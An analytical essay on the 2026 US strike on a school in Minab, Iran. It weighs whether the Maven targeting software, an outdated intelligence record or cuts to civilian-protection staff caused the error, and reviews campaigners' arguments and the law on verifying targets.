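What officials have said about the DIA's coding already makes the first account unlikely, and the history of the DIA entry would probably be enough to rule it out. That history could not distinguish between the other two accounts, which would require the old war plans and Maven's logs, if the military kept them. If a plan from 2015 already had a missile aimed at this building, any recommendation from Maven changed little. If the building was one of the hundreds of late additions and Maven had ranked it highly, software may be the reason it was on the list that morning.

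The Pentagon's investigators should have had access to most of these records, but their report is unpublished. Stewart and Ali (2026), in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, reported the demand for its release on 13 July. The same month, CNN reported that the military had delayed a separate intelligence review tied to the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. That review might have explained why the database was wrong. In October, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), Bloomberg reported that Hegseth's advisers had told staff the main report would not be released until after the 3 November elections at the earliest, though it had been nearly finished for months. The elections have passed, and the Pentagon has still not released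 the report.

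## What human review the target list received

People almost certainly approved the attack on the Minab compound, so Asaro's word "unsupervised" is wrong if he meant that software acted alone. It fits better if he meant that people approved the target without really checking it. The word could also describe a military that had removed the checks most likely to catch the error. There is good evidence for this, because the Pentagon pushed out most of its civilian-protection specialists during the year before the strike.

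More than one of these can be true, since officers are more likely to approve an unchecked target when the people who would have checked it have gone.

### Whether a person approved the strike

David Petraeus said on 23 October 2026, at a conference run by the Indian broadcaster NDTV, that AI had helped with the targeting but that a person had made the decision. EconoTimes presents the remark as his own assessment. Petraeus ran CENTCOM from 2008 to 2010, years before Project Maven began. He knows how such approvals normally work, but there is no sign that he knows who gave this one.

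People involved in the Pentagon's internal review provide better evidence. They told Bloomberg that some CENTCOM staff had trusted Maven's recommendations too much, but they still described the software as informing a human decision. If nobody had approved the strike, they would have had good reason to say so. Pentagon officials also insist that Maven doesn't select or remove targets by itself, according to The Yeshiva World. These officials have an interest in saying so, but CNN reported, much less flatteringly, that senior officers bypassed warnings about old intelligence, which also implies that officers were making the decisions.

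A commander can approve a long list in one sitting, so the approval doesn't show how closely the officer looked at each target. Nobody has said publicly whether anyone considered the school's entry separately.

### What the reviewers checked

US targeting doctrine makes commanders responsible for deciding whether to strike a target and for telling military objects from civilian ones. It also includes an optional step, target vetting, in which staff check whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate. Vetting was the step most likely to expose an outdated record.

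According to The Decoder, a former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip vetting for strikes on the first day of a new campaign. CENTCOM did review its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether that review included vetting. Either the vetting missed the school, even though it had a football pitch and a website, or CENTCOM skipped the step designed to catch this kind of mistake.

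According to Just Security, a law and policy journal, CENTCOM officers reportedly created the coordinates from the DIA's old data without comparing it with current images or intelligence. That would be a clear failure of target verification, the check before an attack that the object is military and not civilian. It may also have seemed reasonable to the officers, who may have assumed that the DIA had already checked its own entry, just as planners assumed the CIA had before the Belgrade strike.

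Brian Hudson's essay *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (Foreign Policy In Focus, 2026) argues that people are not exercising independent judgment if they see only a final recommendation, cannot inspect the data behind it and have seconds to decide. On the first point, the material given to the commander at Minab described a military facility. It is not known whether he could see the date of the image or the age of the record, but the time he had can be estimated.

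### How much time a fast campaign leaves

Before the war, the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps, which had tested Maven in exercises, had a widely quoted goal of using it to make 1,000 targeting decisions an hour. These included decisions to dismiss targets as well as choose them. Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology described the goal in *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024). She also reported that about 20 people using Maven could match the output of a targeting cell that had needed some 2,000 people during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

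If twenty people reviewed 1,000 targets in an hour, each target would get an average of 72 seconds of one person's attention. This calculation is based on an Army goal, and nobody has reported that CENTCOM worked at that speed or with that number of reviewers.

The reported pace of strikes on Iran was much slower. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, a Newsweek analysis (O'Connor, 2026), gives more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 by the end of the first month. That is about 42 an hour on the first day and about 17 an hour afterwards. These figures may include Israeli strikes, since the article gives them in an account of the joint US-Israeli campaign, but Hudson cites a similar total of 13,500 for US strikes.

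The table applies the same imaginary team of 20 to different periods of review.

| When 20 people review 1,000 targets | Attention per target |
|---|---|
| In one hour, the Army corps's goal | 72 seconds |
| In 24 hours, each person working an 8-hour shift | just under 10 minutes |
| In 24 hours, with all 20 working throughout | about 29 minutes |
| Over two weeks of 8-hour days | about 2 hours 15 minutes |

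The last row is probably the most relevant to Minab. The missiles hit a fixed site on the first morning of a war that the United States had chosen when to start, so its planners could review the target before the shooting began, unlike a missile launcher spotted on the tenth day. The pace of the first day is therefore a poor explanation for the mistake. Rushed planning is a better one if the school was among the hundreds of locations that planners added in the final weeks, but it is not known whether it was.

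More time would have helped only if the reviewers had current information. A recent satellite image showed the playground, and 72 seconds may be long enough to notice one. An officer who had only the old record could not have learned from it that the building was a school, no matter how long the review lasted.

Maven could have freed time for such checks, since Bloomberg's sources said it cut hours of work on target lists to minutes. But Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told O'Connor that militaries mainly use these systems to generate as many potential high-value targets as possible. If CENTCOM used the saved time to make a longer list, each target would have got no more attention than before.

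### Why people accept a machine's recommendation

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it enough. It can lead someone to follow bad advice, which psychologists call an error of commission, or to miss a problem because the machine didn't flag it, which they call an error of omission. Both could have happened at Minab. Officers may have accepted a site because Maven recommended it, and some staff reportedly expected Maven to warn them about old intelligence.

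In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn report the best-known experiment on automation bias in a military setting. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Participants made a first guess, and some then received advice from a human analyst or an AI system and could change their answer. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among people who knew the most. The result suggests that training could help, but the participants were members of the public playing a game, without an officer's experience or responsibility.

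Experiments in medicine have found that wrong suggestions from software can make professionals much less accurate. For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers deliberately made 12 of the suggestions wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80 percent of the images correctly when the suggestion was right, and about 20 percent when it was wrong. Even the most experienced fell from 82 percent to 46 percent. Their task was fairly similar to that of an analyst looking at a building that the software has already labelled.

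More recent work suggests that training does not remove the problem. In a 2025 trial, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six cases to diagnose with advice from ChatGPT. All the doctors had completed a course on using AI. For half of them, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three cases. Those doctors scored 73 percent on average, against 85 percent for the others. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points.

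None of these experiments can establish what happened at CENTCOM. Researchers in the medical trials also planted far more errors than a working system would make, which could skew the results either way. Frequent errors give people more chances to be misled but also make them suspicious. An officer who has seen Maven give good recommendations for months may be less alert than a doctor who has just caught a system making a mistake.

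Trust in Maven is also hard to separate from trust in the database. An officer in 2010 who read "military facility" in a DIA record would probably have believed it too. Automation bias is part of the explanation only if people trusted the entry more, or checked it less, because it came through Maven. Bloomberg's sources evidently thought so, but no one has published a comparison that would test it.

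Officials told The New York Times in March that human error was a more likely cause than new technology. Automation bias is compatible with that account, because a person who fails to check a machine's recommendation has made a human error, which the software may have made more likely.

*When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) gives an example of this division of labour from a 2019 raid in Syria. During the US attack on the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a nearby vehicle that human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack on it, which killed two men and blew off the right arm of a third, Barakat. He said they were farm labourers on their way home from an olive press. The US military rejected his claim of harm. If Barakat is right, Maven correctly detected a vehicle but did not identify the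 people inside, and the commander called in the attack without knowing who they were.

### The specialists the Pentagon had cut

After years of heavy civilian losses in Iraq and Afghanistan, the Pentagon had set up a programme called Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response, whose staff worked to find out who might be in or near a target. They were placed in the main regional commands, including CENTCOM, where they tried to understand daily life around possible targets. The programme's central office, the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, opened in 2023.

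Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth considered cutting the programme soon after he took office in 2025 and asked the top commanders for their views. According to Rose and Allam (2026), in *Top Commanders Told Hegseth Not to Cut Civilian Protection Program, Poll Showed*, he offered three options:

- cut 65 percent of the staff but keep the programme running
- keep only a small office in Washington
- abolish the programme

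Nine commanders chose the first option, which preserved the most. Two others rejected all three and asked to keep the full programme.

CENTCOM's leaders wanted to keep all 16 of their specialists and warned in a memo that cutting the team would lead to "an increased risk of target misidentification". The warning is strong evidence because it came from the headquarters that later ran the Iran campaign, about a year before this type of error happened.

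Hegseth cut the central office anyway, from 40 people in January 2025 to nine by the end of the year, according to an unreleased Pentagon report described in *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026). The office also scrapped a database of civilian-harm records and began developing an AI assistant to speed up its assessments. Two defence officials told Turse that the remaining staff were not allowed to investigate major incidents such as Minab.

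The losses at CENTCOM matter more here because its staff worked closest to the target list. The Economist reported that the CENTCOM team had shrunk to a third of its earlier size, according to Hvylya, a Ukrainian news site. If the earlier size was the 16 in the memo, about five people were left. The worst losses were among planners and people in the strike cells, the teams that direct attacks. Their job there was to flag changes on the ground that made a target dangerous to civilians.

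According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg found that civilian-harm specialists did not assess the school site before the strike, and attributed their absence to the staff cuts and to decisions that changed the team's role.

A specialist would plausibly have found the school. Anyone estimating how many civilians were near the compound would have had to look at the neighbouring buildings, and could have found the school's website even if the DIA's record counted it as part of the base. The central office had people who knew targeting well. ProPublica reported in March that one supervisor there was a veteran strike-team targeter who had also investigated war crimes for the United Nations. But 16 people could not have studied every target closely either. With 1,000 targets, each person would have had more than 60, compared with 200 each for a team of five.

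Madison Hunke of the Center for Civilians in Conflict, which supports programmes of this kind, told Turse that the programme's central office had little time to show its value before the cuts. Wes Bryant, the office's former chief of civilian-harm assessments, says that what remains has almost no influence on operations. He was pushed out himself, so he has a personal stake, but the staff numbers support his account.

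These cuts are the best-documented gap in the list's supervision, and they fit poorly with a claim that puts AI at the centre. Officials told Rose and Allam that Hegseth regarded the focus on protecting civilians as "woke" and at odds with "maximum lethality". No source suggests that he cut the staff because he thought Maven could do their work. The cuts and the software may still have made each other more dangerous, because planners could produce target lists faster just as they lost most of the colleagues who might have questioned an entry.

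By August, after public criticism, the Pentagon was considering whether to restore part of the programme.

### Whether AI could have caught the mistake

Supporters of military AI can fairly point out that people had more than nine years to correct the record and did not. Software can compare every entry with recent images and public websites, and repeat the comparison the night before an attack. Few analysts could do this for thousands of sites.

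Since the strike, CENTCOM has worked with Palantir and the Pentagon's Maven office to make dozens of changes to the Maven Smart System, according to The Yeshiva World. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. CENTCOM also uses more public information about civilian activity and has tightened its procedures for updating old targets before officers authorise a strike.

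Such checks would probably have helped at Minab, but Maven still cannot correct the official intelligence databases. It can only alert someone, who may ignore the alert. CNN's sources say officers did so before the strike.

The new checks could also encourage errors of omission. Staff who know that Maven screens for schools may stop looking for them, leaving no other protection for a school that Maven misses. To judge the risk, outsiders would need to know how many known civilian buildings the software misses in a test and how often it raises false alarms that lead people to ignore it. CENTCOM hasn't published either number.

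### Civilian deaths after Maven reached Somalia

If AI makes targeting more careful, civilian deaths should fall when a military starts using it, other things being equal. Airwars looked for such a fall in Somalia and found none. It published the study, *Maven's dawn* (2026), on 18 November, during the CCW conference in Geneva.

The study relies on the journalist Katrina Manson's finding that Maven's image-recognition software arrived in December 2017 at Baledogle, a Somali airbase used by US special forces. Airwars counted alleged US strikes and the minimum number of civilians they killed in the two years before that date and the two years after. The totals below come from *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), Bot Mutiny's summary of the study, and the deaths per strike are calculated from them.

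| Somalia | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Most of the rise in deaths came from the rise in strikes. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The remaining 19 deaths reflect a higher rate. The higher rate is less certain than the overall increase because it is based on roughly nine harmful strikes in the first period and a little over 30 in the second, few enough that chance alone could produce the difference.

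The larger number of strikes could itself be an effect of Maven, which the Pentagon built to find more targets and speed up attacks, but other things changed at about the same time. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", and his administration loosened rules that had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. It also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military used private contractors more. Any of these changes could have increased strikes and civilian deaths without AI.

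The casualty counts are also uncertain. In early 2020, US Africa Command acknowledged only two civilian casualties in Somalia in more than a decade, according to The Intercept (2020). Airwars relies on local reports, which it grades by the number and quality of the sources. An archived version of its tally, *US Forces in Somalia*, gives a minimum of 91 civilian deaths from the better-supported reports across all the years it covers. The study's figure is 104 for four years alone. Airwars may have added cases since or counted weaker reports, and the choice of which reports to count could affect the two periods differently.

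The study therefore cannot show that Maven caused more civilian deaths, and Shabibi concludes only that there is no evidence that the software reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. That is a reasonable answer to Palantir, whose spokesperson told him that Maven's technology was critical to protecting civilians. It is less informative about Minab, because the early software in Somalia searched drone video for objects, while the main suspicion in the Iranian case is that a later system passed on an old database record.

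A better study would compare strikes that used Maven with similar strikes that did not, all conducted under the same rules. But the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI. According to Airwars, the Pentagon first publicly linked Maven to particular strikes in February 2024, after US forces attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. That was more than six years after the software reached Somalia.

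## How campaigners argue from Minab to human control

In his November claim, Asaro linked an AI target list directly to the children's deaths. The organisations he works with were more cautious. Their main papers from the summer of 2026 do not name Minab, and the group that made the most use of the case before the Geneva conference admitted it did not know how far AI had been involved.

### What the groups said before the conference

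The Lemkin Institute's *Statement on Artificial Intelligence, War, and the New Dystopia* (2026), dated 26 April, opens by blaming AI systems for speeding up the killing of civilians, "including over 150 schoolgirls in Minab". It later says that the extent of AI's involvement in the strike "remains unclear". People who read only the opening paragraph will come away with a much stronger claim than the institute was prepared to defend. That paragraph also counts all the dead as schoolgirls, so campaigners were making much the same mistake about the number more than six months before Asaro's November claim.

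The institute demanded thorough human review before every strike. It also called for binding rules on AI in war, including a ban on fully autonomous weapons, and cited the bans on chemical weapons and landmines as models.

Stop Killer Robots had an early opportunity to raise the case when Jennifer Menninger spoke for the coalition four days after the strike, at the CCW expert group's meeting in Geneva from 2 to 6 March. In her statement, published by Stop Killer Robots (2026), she welcomed a line in the draft text saying that responsibility cannot pass to machines, and insisted that chains of command must always be human. No one had yet reported the US military's preliminary findings.

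By August much more was known, but the coalition still didn't use the case. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), its briefing for the November conference, mentions only reports that link military AI to serious harm to civilians, "for example, in deployments by the US in Iran", and links to a Bloomberg story of 5 March about the US military using AI to speed up its operations. It bases its argument for a treaty on the use of autonomous weapons in Ukraine and on political support: 130 countries want a binding instrument, and more than 70 are ready to negotiate from the existing draft. The coalition asked for negotiations of no more than a year. If the conference could not agree by consensus, it wanted states to use a procedure in the convention that lets a majority of members, 65 or more, call a negotiating conference. None of the titles listed in Stop Killer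 Robots' *SKR research and resources* for June to October mentions Minab either.

ICRAC, the group Asaro chairs, seems to have published no statement on the strike. It had raised the general problem a year earlier, in a submission to the UN Secretary-General, posted by Nolan (2025), that focused on AI-enabled targeting. Laura Nolan is a software engineer who left Google over Project Maven, so ICRAC was already paying attention to this kind of software before Minab.

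The most detailed campaign paper is Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a briefing for UN talks in June. It cites reports that US forces used Maven with Claude to identify priority targets in Iran and help choose munitions. It also says that "some critics" attributed targeting errors and civilian casualties to over-reliance on AI. Human Rights Watch did not endorse that criticism or name the school in the main text, although it had investigated the strike in March. The paper's source for the criticism is a May article from the Arms Control Association, whose account of an AI-generated target list has little support elsewhere.

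Human Rights Watch called for an immediate moratorium on using any AI system as the basis for targeting decisions. It also warned against treating AI as a single weapon to define and regulate in isolation. That warning weakens the Lemkin Institute's comparison with landmines, because Maven is a collection of programs and data with many uses rather than an object that a treaty can ban, as a landmine is.

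The organisation campaigns separately for a treaty on autonomous weapons. On 1 September, Bonnie Docherty told the expert group that its draft was a valuable framework, in a statement Human Rights Watch published as *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026). A week later, Human Rights Watch described the November conference as the decisive moment to begin negotiations (*UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing*, 2026). Four days before it opened, Human Rights Watch warned that failure would leave civilians dangerously exposed (*Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat*, 2026).

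Amnesty International's *Joint Statement on Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Warfare* (2026) made the most radical demand on 16 June. It called on states to stop using AI tools in military targeting and on companies to stop supplying such tools. Stop Killer Robots signed it, according to CADE's *Rights groups call for halt to AI use in military*. The statement did not name Minab, and it said that much remained unclear about the precise role of AI in the attacks on Iran.

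Action on Armed Violence, a British charity, started from the technology. Overton (2026), in *AI Weapons and the Danger of Losing Human Control*, connected the growing use of AI in targeting with the fact that AI systems are becoming harder to understand. On the public evidence, that worry fits Minab poorly, because an outdated label in a database is easy to understand once somebody looks at it.

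| Document | Names Minab | AI's role in Iran | Main demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lemkin Institute, April | Yes | Sped up the killing, but extent of involvement at Minab unclear | Human review of every strike, binding rules |
| Human Rights Watch, June | Not in the main text | Reportedly identified targets; "some critics" blame over-reliance | Moratorium on AI as the basis for targeting decisions |
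| Amnesty International and others, June | No | Allowed more and faster strikes, precise role unclear | Halt to AI in targeting |
| Stop Killer Robots, August | No | Reports link it to serious harm | Treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons |

Campaigners had good reasons to leave Minab out. The facts about AI were uncertain, and a government that opposed a treaty could have used any mistake against them. The strike was also a poor fit for the talks they were trying to influence. Opinio Juris' *Human Rights in the Shadow of Military Exceptionalism* (2026) explains that UN discussions of military AI were until recently largely confined to autonomous weapons, a "narrow subset" of its uses. The General Assembly began a wider process in 2024, which led to the June talks. Decision-support software such as Maven belongs in this wider process, which has so far consisted of a report and exchanges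 of views.

Others also called for limits without relying on the Minab strike. On 25 August the UN Secretary-General and the International Committee of the Red Cross renewed their three-year-old call for a treaty. Ludwig (2026) reports in *The UN and Red Cross Are Calling for Restrictions on AI Drones* that they pointed to the speed of technical progress and to warnings from the engineers who build these systems. The Stop Killer Robots Youth Network (2026), which has more than 200 members in over 50 countries, used Gaza as its example when it called meaningful human control a "non-negotiable standard".

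### The argument in seven steps

No organisation set out the whole argument from Minab to a legal rule. Put together from their papers and Asaro's remarks, it goes roughly like this:

1. A US missile hit the school because a target list still showed the building as military. (The evidence is strong, though the US government has not formally accepted it.)
2. AI software helped to make or rank that list. (Disputed for this building. Maven helped with lists for the campaign, but the school's record was probably older than Maven.)
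3. The software produced targets faster than people could check them. (Disputed for Minab, a fixed site that planners could study before the war.)
4. The people who approved the strike therefore had no real chance to judge it. (Unknown. No official has said what they looked at or for how long.)
5. Someone who approves an attack without a real chance to judge it does not control it in the way that matters morally. (A moral claim, which does not depend on what happened in Minab.)
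6. Existing law and military procedures do not reliably prevent such attacks. (A legal and practical claim, for which one strike is limited evidence.)
7. States should therefore agree on a binding rule that requires meaningful human control over each use of force.

The disputed facts are all in the middle of the argument, which is about AI. Without them, the argument is that the military attacked a school it had failed to check, and that it should have to check its targets whatever technology it uses to choose them. That argument is sound, but it isn't a reason for new rules specifically about AI.

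The argument has another gap. A rule requiring human control over each use of force could apply to target-list software as well as to autonomous weapons, but the treaty campaign is about autonomous weapons. Some writers close the gap by stretching the term. Ludwig includes "AI targeting systems" among the machines commonly known as killer robots, and counts the war in Iran among those in which armies have deployed autonomous weapons. Some weapons used in Iran may be autonomous, but a Tomahawk flying to coordinates that officers have approved is not.

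The philosopher Robert Sparrow, who founded ICRAC with Asaro and two others, is more careful about which weapons he calls autonomous. In Jacobin's *The Killer AI Robots Are Already Here* (2026), an interviewer asked him about a Russian drone that had reportedly killed three civilians in Ukraine on its own. Sparrow supports a ban on autonomous weapons, but he was not convinced that this drone was fully autonomous, because a person had decided to attack gas cylinders, chosen a petrol station and launched the drone towards it. By that standard, the Minab missiles were even less autonomous, because their targets had already been selected.

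### What meaningful human control means

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from Article 36, a small British organisation named after the treaty article that requires states to review new weapons. The British government had said that people would always control its weapons. In an April 2013 paper on that policy, Article 36 objected that the promise meant little unless the government explained what kind of control it had in mind. The organisation asked for meaningful human control over individual attacks, using "meaningful" to exclude cases in which a person is formally part of the process but makes no difference to it.

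Heather Roff and Richard Moyes explained the idea of human control in a 2016 briefing for Article 36. They assumed that nearly everyone finds it unacceptable for a machine to use force with no human control, and that a person who presses a button because a computer tells them to, without understanding the situation, is not really in control. They concluded that control requires predictable and reliable technology, accurate information about the target and its surroundings, time for a person to judge and intervene, and someone who can be held to account.

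Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed a less demanding standard in a 2015 primer for a Washington think tank. They said operators should make informed, conscious decisions and know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to act lawfully. They also wanted the weapon to be tested and its operators trained. They pointed out that a very demanding definition of human control would rule out many older weapons that nobody calls autonomous, such as the unguided bombs of the Second World War.

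This difference matters in Minab, where the commander had material that described a military facility. He lacked control under Roff and Moyes's version because the information was false, but he might have had it under Horowitz and Scharre's because he made a conscious decision based on what he had been told. A rule that uses the phrase without specifying a version could therefore permit the approval that campaigners want it to forbid.

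The Lemkin Institute illustrates the value of human review with the story of Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 correctly judged that an automated warning of a US nuclear attack was false. Petrov doubted the warning because the system showed only five missiles, far fewer than he expected in a real first strike, and ground radar did not confirm them. An officer with only the old record of the Minab compound would have had no comparable reason for doubt. He would have needed a recent image or a colleague who knew about the school.

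### Two conditions and the school's record

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, then both at Delft University of Technology, gave the most developed account of the idea in 2018. They drew on the work of John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who hold that people are responsible for an action when it comes from a process that is their own and responds to reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extended this to systems of people and machines, and arrived at two conditions.

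The first requirement, which they call tracking, is that the system must respond to the relevant human reasons and the facts that bear on them. If people have a good reason not to attack schools, the system should behave differently when a building becomes a school. Nobody has to be watching at every moment, as long as the change affects what the system does.

The school's record clearly failed this test. It stayed the same after the building became a school, even though an analyst had noticed the changes. The US military's process would have treated the building the same way whether or not children were studying in it.

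However, much of this failure was in place before Maven could have contributed. Paper files that nobody updated would also have failed to respond to reasons. Maven made things worse only if it spread the record further or faster than people would have, or gave officers false confidence in the record. Some CENTCOM staff reportedly expected the software to flag old intelligence. If they relaxed their own checks as a result, Maven weakened the connection between the facts about the building and the decision to attack it, even though it had not created the error.

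The other condition, tracing, is that the outcome can be traced back to at least one person who designed or used the system and who understood, or could have understood, what it might do. That person must also have been able to see that others could fairly hold them responsible. Stop Killer Robots made a similar point in March when it insisted that chains of command must be human.

Several people could meet this condition in the Minab case:

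- The analysts responsible for the DIA record understood the database, but they may not have known that planners were about to use this entry.
- The officers who created the coordinates knew that a missile would follow them, but may have assumed that someone else had verified the building.
- The commander knew he was ordering an attack and could have asked how old the information was.
- Palantir's engineers knew that Maven depended on the data it received, but did not choose the target.

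The condition requires only that a person could have understood, so the commander probably satisfies it even if he knew nothing about the school. The case is stronger if CNN's sources are right that senior officers bypassed warnings about outdated intelligence, because an officer who read such a warning and went ahead would have understood the risk. That report is the most damaging to the officers, but if it is accurate, it is also the best evidence that people had some control over the strike.

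The process therefore failed the tracking condition, because it did not respond to the fact that the building was a school. But there were probably people who could answer for the result, which would meet the other condition. This describes Minab better than saying simply that humans had lost control to a machine. It also suggests that a rule about who approves strikes would not be enough, because the tracking failure was mostly in how the military kept its records.

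### Asaro's case against delegating the decision to kill

Asaro made his main argument in a 2012 article for the *International Review of the Red Cross*, long before the strike. He began with the right to life, which states may override only under limited conditions. He argued that deciding whether those conditions hold takes human judgment, because someone has to interpret the rules and see whether they fit the situation. He thought the laws of war require the same judgment, since soldiers must distinguish civilians from fighters and weigh civilian harm against military advantage. In his view, a machine cannot make this kind of judgment, even though it can apply a rule.

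He also argued from due process that people whose lives are at stake are owed a decision by someone who can understand their circumstances and question whether a rule should apply to them. He derived from this a duty not to give a machine or an automated process the authority to start using lethal force unless a human has determined, in every case, that the force is legitimate. He wanted states to write this duty into a treaty before autonomous weapons became common.

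If Asaro's 2012 argument is right, it would be wrong to let a machine decide to kill even if the machine never hit a school and made fewer errors than any officer. A mistake is therefore poor evidence for the argument. Suppose that software had selected the naval buildings in Minab, left out the school and fired without asking anyone. The children would have lived, but the attack would still have been wrong by Asaro's standard. If people had instead put the school on the target list by misreading a paper map, the children would have died even though no one had delegated a decision to a machine.

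Minab was probably closer to the second case. A person seems to have approved the attack, so the decision to kill was not delegated in the ordinary sense. The strike more directly supports a narrower claim, that people who approve targets without checking them will sometimes kill civilians.

Asaro could answer that the duty he describes requires a determination that the use of force is legitimate, and that a signature on a list is not necessarily a determination. At Minab, the last person to make a considered judgment that the building was military may have done so when it still belonged to the base. If everyone who later handled its entry on the list took that judgment for granted, nobody decided in 2026 that the building was a lawful target. The decision might have been left by default to an automated process, in the broad sense his article gives that term.

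This reading makes the 2012 argument relevant to Minab, but also makes it much broader. If an old entry passed from office to office counts as an automated process, so does much of military bureaucracy, including the bureaucracy behind the 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. Some people will think this conclusion is right, but then the duty is no longer mainly about machines, and a treaty limited to autonomous weapons would deal with only a small part of it.

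Asaro seems to have become somewhat less strict since then. By 2025, he accepted that a supervised weapon might select some military targets on its own.

### Whether bad data and haste explain the strike

Critics of the campaigners' argument can say that the Minab strike resulted from bad data and perhaps haste, not too much autonomy. Amnesty International UK's *New investigation demands accountability for deadly US strike on school* gives them some support. It says that guided weapons hit the school and 12 other structures, and raises the concern that US forces relied on outdated intelligence and did not verify the target, both of which could happen without AI. *AI, international law, and the Minab test*, an article on the justice news site JusticeInfo, calls the label "first AI war" misleading and treats the strike as a probable case of mistaken identification that was only "possibly" linked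 to an AI system.

According to Amnesty International USA, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei said that even if the military had used his company's model Claude in the strike, this would not have crossed the company's red lines, because "a human made that final call, not Claude".

Campaigners reply that a human's final decision can be meaningless. The Youth Network argues that automation bias and time pressure undermine real decisions even where a person is nominally in charge. Human Rights Watch adds that an officer who cannot test what the system shows may be applying the law to a picture of the situation that is wrong in ways the screen does not reveal. It also argues that a military that chooses software to act faster should not be able to "manufacture the very time pressure that it then invokes" to explain why it did not check.

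The campaigners' best evidence comes from Gaza. Journalists at +972 Magazine reported that Israeli officers spent about 20 seconds on each person nominated by a system called Lavender, often only to confirm that the target was a man. One officer described himself as a rubber stamp. If those accounts are accurate, software can produce names so quickly that human approval changes almost nothing. Nobody has published comparable evidence about Minab.

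The reply to Amodei's point is convincing. A person can make the final call without being in control, so the campaigners are right to ask what that person knew. Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* makes the same objection to the US officials who blamed human error. AI systems shape the intelligence that people see, so it may be a mistake to treat human error as separate from the software.

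The reply is weaker against the explanation that bad data caused the strike. Planners could study this site before the war, and more time would have helped only if they had looked at something newer than the record. If they didn't because Maven made the entry look reliable, or because they were working through a longer list than they could have made by hand, the campaigners are right about Minab. If CENTCOM would have trusted a DIA entry in any case, the campaigners' argument about speed is still good, but it doesn't explain this strike.

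The campaigners' own proposals also differ on human control. Amnesty International and its co-signatories say that meaningful human control over these systems is not possible in their current form, and that putting a "human in the loop" cannot fix them. Stop Killer Robots signed that statement, but in its treaty campaign it presents meaningful human control as a standard that states can write into law. The two positions are compatible if the standard is meant to rule out today's targeting software until it improves, which is roughly what Human Rights Watch proposes with its moratorium. But campaigners would then have to say which improvements would be enough, and CENTCOM can already point to the checks it added to Maven after the strike.

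A moratorium in force before the war might not have protected the school. It would have taken Maven out of the planning, but the DIA's record would still have listed the building as military, and officers preparing a target list by hand would have started from that record. They might have made a shorter list that left the school out, or they might have ranked the naval compound high because it was an obvious target near the Strait of Hormuz.

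## What existing law required and who is responsible

The United States already had a legal duty to check that the building in Minab was military before attacking it, whatever software its planners used. Most lawyers who have written about the strike think the military probably breached that duty. They disagree about whether anyone committed a war crime, mainly because courts and governments differ on whether recklessness is enough.

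In March, Asaro asked who would be responsible if something went wrong. The state is the easiest to hold responsible under the law, and it is much harder to make a case against any one person or company.

### The rules on targets, checks and doubt

The main rules are in the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty that the United States, Israel and Iran have not ratified. But its central rules on targeting are also customary law, which binds states that have not joined the treaty.

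| Duty | Article of the Protocol | US position |
|---|---|---|
| Attack only military objectives | 52(2) | Accepts the rule, but excuses a reasonable mistake made in good faith |
| Take constant care, and do everything feasible to verify the target | 57(1) and 57(2)(a) | Accepts feasible precautions as a legal requirement, and reads them as a duty of diligence |
| Treat a normally civilian object as civilian in case of doubt | 52(3) | Since 2023, recognises a duty to presume protection unless the available information indicates a military objective |

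The first duty, which lawyers call distinction, depends on what a building is at the time of the attack. A military objective must contribute effectively to military action, and destroying it must bring a definite advantage in the circumstances at the time. Joseph Orenstein, a retired US Army lawyer, stresses in *When Intelligence Fails* (Just Security, 2026) that this requires an up-to-date assessment. He considers the naval base a lawful target but not the school, even though the school had once been part of the base.

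Article 57 applies to those who plan or decide on an attack. "Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances, given their time, information and equipment. The United States accepts the general rule on precautions as customary law, according to Akshaya Kumar of Human Rights Watch in *Was the Attack on an Iranian Primary School a War Crime?* (2026). She notes that under the Pentagon's Law of War Manual, forces must act in good faith on the information available to them, and accidents or poor judgment are not violations by themselves. Some states, including Australia, France and the Netherlands, interpret the duty more strictly, as requiring accurate intelligence about protected sites before an attack.

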